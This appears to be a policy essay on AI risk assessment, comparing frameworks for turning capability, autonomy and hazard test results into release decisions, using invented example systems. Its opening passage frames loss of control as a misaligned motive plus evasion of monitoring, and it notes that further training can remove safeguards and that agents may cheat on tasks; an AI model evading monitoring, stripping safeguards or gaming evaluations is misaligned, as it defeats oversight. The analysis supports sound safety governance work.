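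Autonomy is necessary for loss of control but not sufficient. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats loss of control as happening only when a misaligned motive, a harmful capability and evasion of monitoring occur together. It also finds that leading systems now differ little in hazardous knowledge but still differ in what they can do autonomously. An autonomy test therefore helps identify which systems need closer attention. Worker's long horizon is a reason to test its motives and the monitoring around it, and good results on either could justify running it with fewer restrictions.

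### The Shanghai AI Laboratory reports

Shanghai AI Lab ran general ability tests and risk-focused tests on the same 18 models (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). The general tests covered coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and agentic tasks. The risk-focused tests covered seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and self-replication.

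The laboratory then sorted the results into three zones. Green means routine release with monitoring, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable outcome. None of the models, all from July 2025 or earlier, crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for hacking. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. It did not assign a zone for collusion between agents, because that risk depends on people and society as well as on the models.

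Giving each danger its own zone avoids the problem that averaging causes for Adviser. The laboratory did use an average elsewhere, to plot each model's capability against its safety. Half of the capability score came from general tests and half from tests of knowledge in the relevant field. The general half weights 11 benchmarks equally, and only two of them test work as an agent, so autonomy makes up about 9% of the capability score.

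Such an average can hide the ability that matters most. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on ten of the 11 general benchmarks, losing only on GAIA, which tests web research and multi-step tool use. But it solved four of 40 hacking puzzles, while GPT-4o solved seven. That gap could easily be chance, since each model had only one run at each puzzle, but it's a good reason to look at the agent results separately.

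The capability score is also unsuitable for a fixed threshold, because it depends on which models are in the comparison. On each benchmark, the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60% on GAIA became 0.98 because the scores ranged from 4.9% to 61.2%. If the laboratory had added a model that scored 90%, Claude's normalized score would have fallen to 0.65.

The February 2026 edition, by Liu and colleagues, updates five of the seven areas and has no section on general capability. It separates uplift from autonomy in hacking, which is more useful for a decision than the old average because the two call for different safeguards.

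### Judging everything together

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the zones to models whose weights anyone can download. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes such models. The green zone allows full release, the yellow zone allows staged or restricted release, and the red zone suspends release.

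Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They recommend one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each. Autonomy is not a separate factor, so an assessor would have to consider it as part of what the model can do. General capability does affect how much testing a model gets, because models that exceed the best closed ones should get the most intensive evaluation.

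The framework would help with Allrounder. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after further training, as well as what the released version does. A biology result of 95 could easily pass 100 after such training. A restricted release is a middle course between full release and none. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own service, and only later published it in full.

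The framework is less useful for Worker because it leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues excluded this danger because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This lack of evidence is a reason not to add extra rules for downloadable models, but the assessor still has to evaluate the danger some other way.

### Access tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access. Anyone could use systems for learning, registered users could use systems for research, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful ones. A system's tier depends on four ratings: capability, autonomy, the consequences of errors in the field of use, and a combined rating for intended use and demonstrated safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any rating indicates.

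This rule is a version of acting on any result. Adviser would go into the top tier if its biology result met that tier's capability standard, however low its autonomy rating. Toh and Jain justify the autonomy rating by arguing that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction, but their rule takes the maximum of the ratings instead of multiplying them. Taking the maximum is safer for biological advice, but it ignores how ratings combine, so a system just below the top tier on all four ratings, like Allrounder, stays in the middle tier.

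Their autonomy rating also measures something different from a time horizon. It runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it is deployed. The middle levels depend on how often a person checks the work. Worker would get a 2 if its operator reviewed each stage of a project and a 3 if the operator let it run for long periods. The rating is reasonable for deciding who may use a particular product, but a user who obtained the weights could remove the checks.

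### Separate levels for each ability

In 2024, METR hoped to develop separate scores for abilities such as social engineering and software development. This would require many more tasks, and testers would have to decide how much evidence each task provides about each ability. Making a phishing site, for example, tests both programming and deception.

Suppose one agent passes 90% of software tasks and 10% of social engineering tasks, while another passes 50% of each. Both average 50%, but the first is the greater concern for an attack that needs only software skill, and the second for a scam that needs both skills. An assessor can see this difference only by looking at the pass rates for each type of task separately.

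METR also recognised that its single score could be wrong for an agent with an unusual mix of abilities. It said testers should be suspicious of results like those of the imaginary Agent B, which often failed short tasks but sometimes completed month-long ones, and should assume the combined score was misleading.

Separate levels are the best starting point for a decision about several dangers, because the assessor can match each level to a threat model.

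### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Most existing thresholds are qualitative or describe a capability, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes. A quantitative risk model would instead estimate how much harm a system is likely to cause:

1. Break the threat model into steps, and estimate how often attackers complete each one without AI.
2. Estimate how much a system with a given test score would raise the chance of completing each step.
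3. Combine the steps into a chance that the whole attempt succeeds.
4. Multiply by the number of attempts and the damage from each success.

Autonomy can affect different parts of the calculation, depending on the danger. For a cyberattack, it can raise the number of attempts. For an attack without human direction, it affects the chance of completing each step. For biological advice, it may not be a factor. Allowing for these differences is the method's main advantage over adding the same number of points for autonomy to every danger.

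Linking a test score to the chance of real success is the hardest part. Even in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the success rate with AI is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. In the invented example, attackers without AI already cause an expected $1 billion of damage a year. Multiplying that by the trial's interval gives $0.24 billion to $2.62 billion, so AI might prevent $0.76 billion of damage or add $1.62 billion. The assessor therefore can't tell from the trial which side of the $1 billion limit the system is on.

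Toh and Jain's proposal also takes this form. The assessor would allow the broadest access that keeps expected risk within a limit set by a regulator, taking into account that broader access weakens control. This is a sensible way to think about release, but they don't say how to quantify the risk.

### Missing, conflicting and unreliable results

A missing result should count as unknown, not as zero. Toh and Jain would give a system with missing safety evidence the narrowest access in its tier, or move it up a tier until the developer supplies the evidence. Either approach gives the developer a reason to run the test.

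If someone used the Shanghai laboratory's capability score for release decisions, a developer could make a model look less capable by skipping tests. When a field has no specific tests, the score consists of the general tests alone. Suppose a model averages 0.3 on general tests and 0.9 on biology tests. Its combined score is 0.6, but it would fall to 0.3 if the developer skipped the biology tests.

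When results conflict, the assessor should find out why before combining them. The testers may have used different versions of the model, scaffolds, targets or safeguards. Sometimes the conflict is within a single report. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past the defences in any of three protected hacking challenges, but their scores include one success each for three models. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall hacking score falls from 0.335 to about 0.27, and MiniMax-M2.1's from 0.153 to about 0.09. The run records should show which account is correct, so averaging the two would be meaningless. If the assessor can't settle a conflict in time, they should use the more worrying result and set a date for another test.

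An unreliable score can still be good enough for a decision if the decision would be the same across the score's plausible range. Worker's horizon could be 17 hours or 200, but both are above the 10-hour threshold. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol start at 11.3 hours, so how cheating is counted wouldn't affect the decision either. With a 60-hour threshold it would, and the assessor would need better tasks before relying on the score.

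For models with downloadable weights, the range should be wider. Tse and colleagues point out that a few more training steps can often remove current safeguards, and that tests of those safeguards can be misleading. They want developers to account for this uncertainty when reporting and using their risk estimates.

### What the record should contain

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to repeat the reasoning from the record. It should include:

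- the action under consideration, and the exact model, scaffold and safeguards
- each threat model, and whether autonomy is a condition, a multiplier or irrelevant in it
- the thresholds, margins and combination rule, with the date on which the developer fixed them
- every result with its range, including failed and abandoned tests
- the tests that nobody ran, and why
- the testers' time, resources, access and expertise, with reasons for thinking they were adequate
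- any conflicts between results, and how the assessor resolved them
- claims that only the developer could verify
- who made the decision, who disagreed, and which result would have changed it
- an expiry date, and the changes that would require new tests sooner

Stelling and colleagues give companies credit for documenting the testers' resources and expertise, and look for a commitment to revise the threat models when open-ended testing finds a new risk. For the last item, Tse and colleagues provide a useful list of changes: new training data, training methods, model design, tools or agent abilities, or a different form of release.

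### Cost, false precision and convenient rules

Deciding separately about each danger costs more than using one score, but the assessor only has to pay for tests that could change the decision. Hacking tests are much more urgent for Worker than a biology trial. Allrounder is expensive to assess because every result is close to its threshold, and adding safeguards may cost less than measuring it more precisely.

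Tse and colleagues would also save money by using lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. That is reasonable for a single release, but ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together make it 2.6 times as large.

An estimate such as $2 billion a year looks far more exact than it is. If the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the damage are each uncertain by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the plausible range is roughly $0.3 billion to $13 billion. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give only a very broad range, not a clear line.

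However, setting a capability threshold also requires these guesses. Someone who sets a biology threshold at 100 has already judged how many people might misuse the system and how much harm is acceptable, perhaps without writing this down. An explicit estimate at least lets others challenge each assumption. Assessors should publish the range and use it to find out which assumption matters most, but they shouldn't use a central estimate to clear a system that has crossed a capability threshold.

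A more serious problem is that a developer can choose the rule after seeing the results. The developer of Adviser would prefer averaging, and the developer of Allrounder would prefer to act only when a result crosses its threshold, with no margin. An overall judgment gives a developer even more freedom to reach the decision it prefers. Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, the same model can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how resilient society is, so a developer could justify a release by being optimistic about other people's defences.

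Developers should therefore fix the rule before testing and report what the other rules would have decided. It would also help if someone else applied the rule, and Toh and Jain recommend an independent body for this. Some judgment is still useful because no written rule covers every combination of abilities. A good compromise is to let the developer's staff decide more strictly than the rule requires, but require outside approval for anything more lenient.
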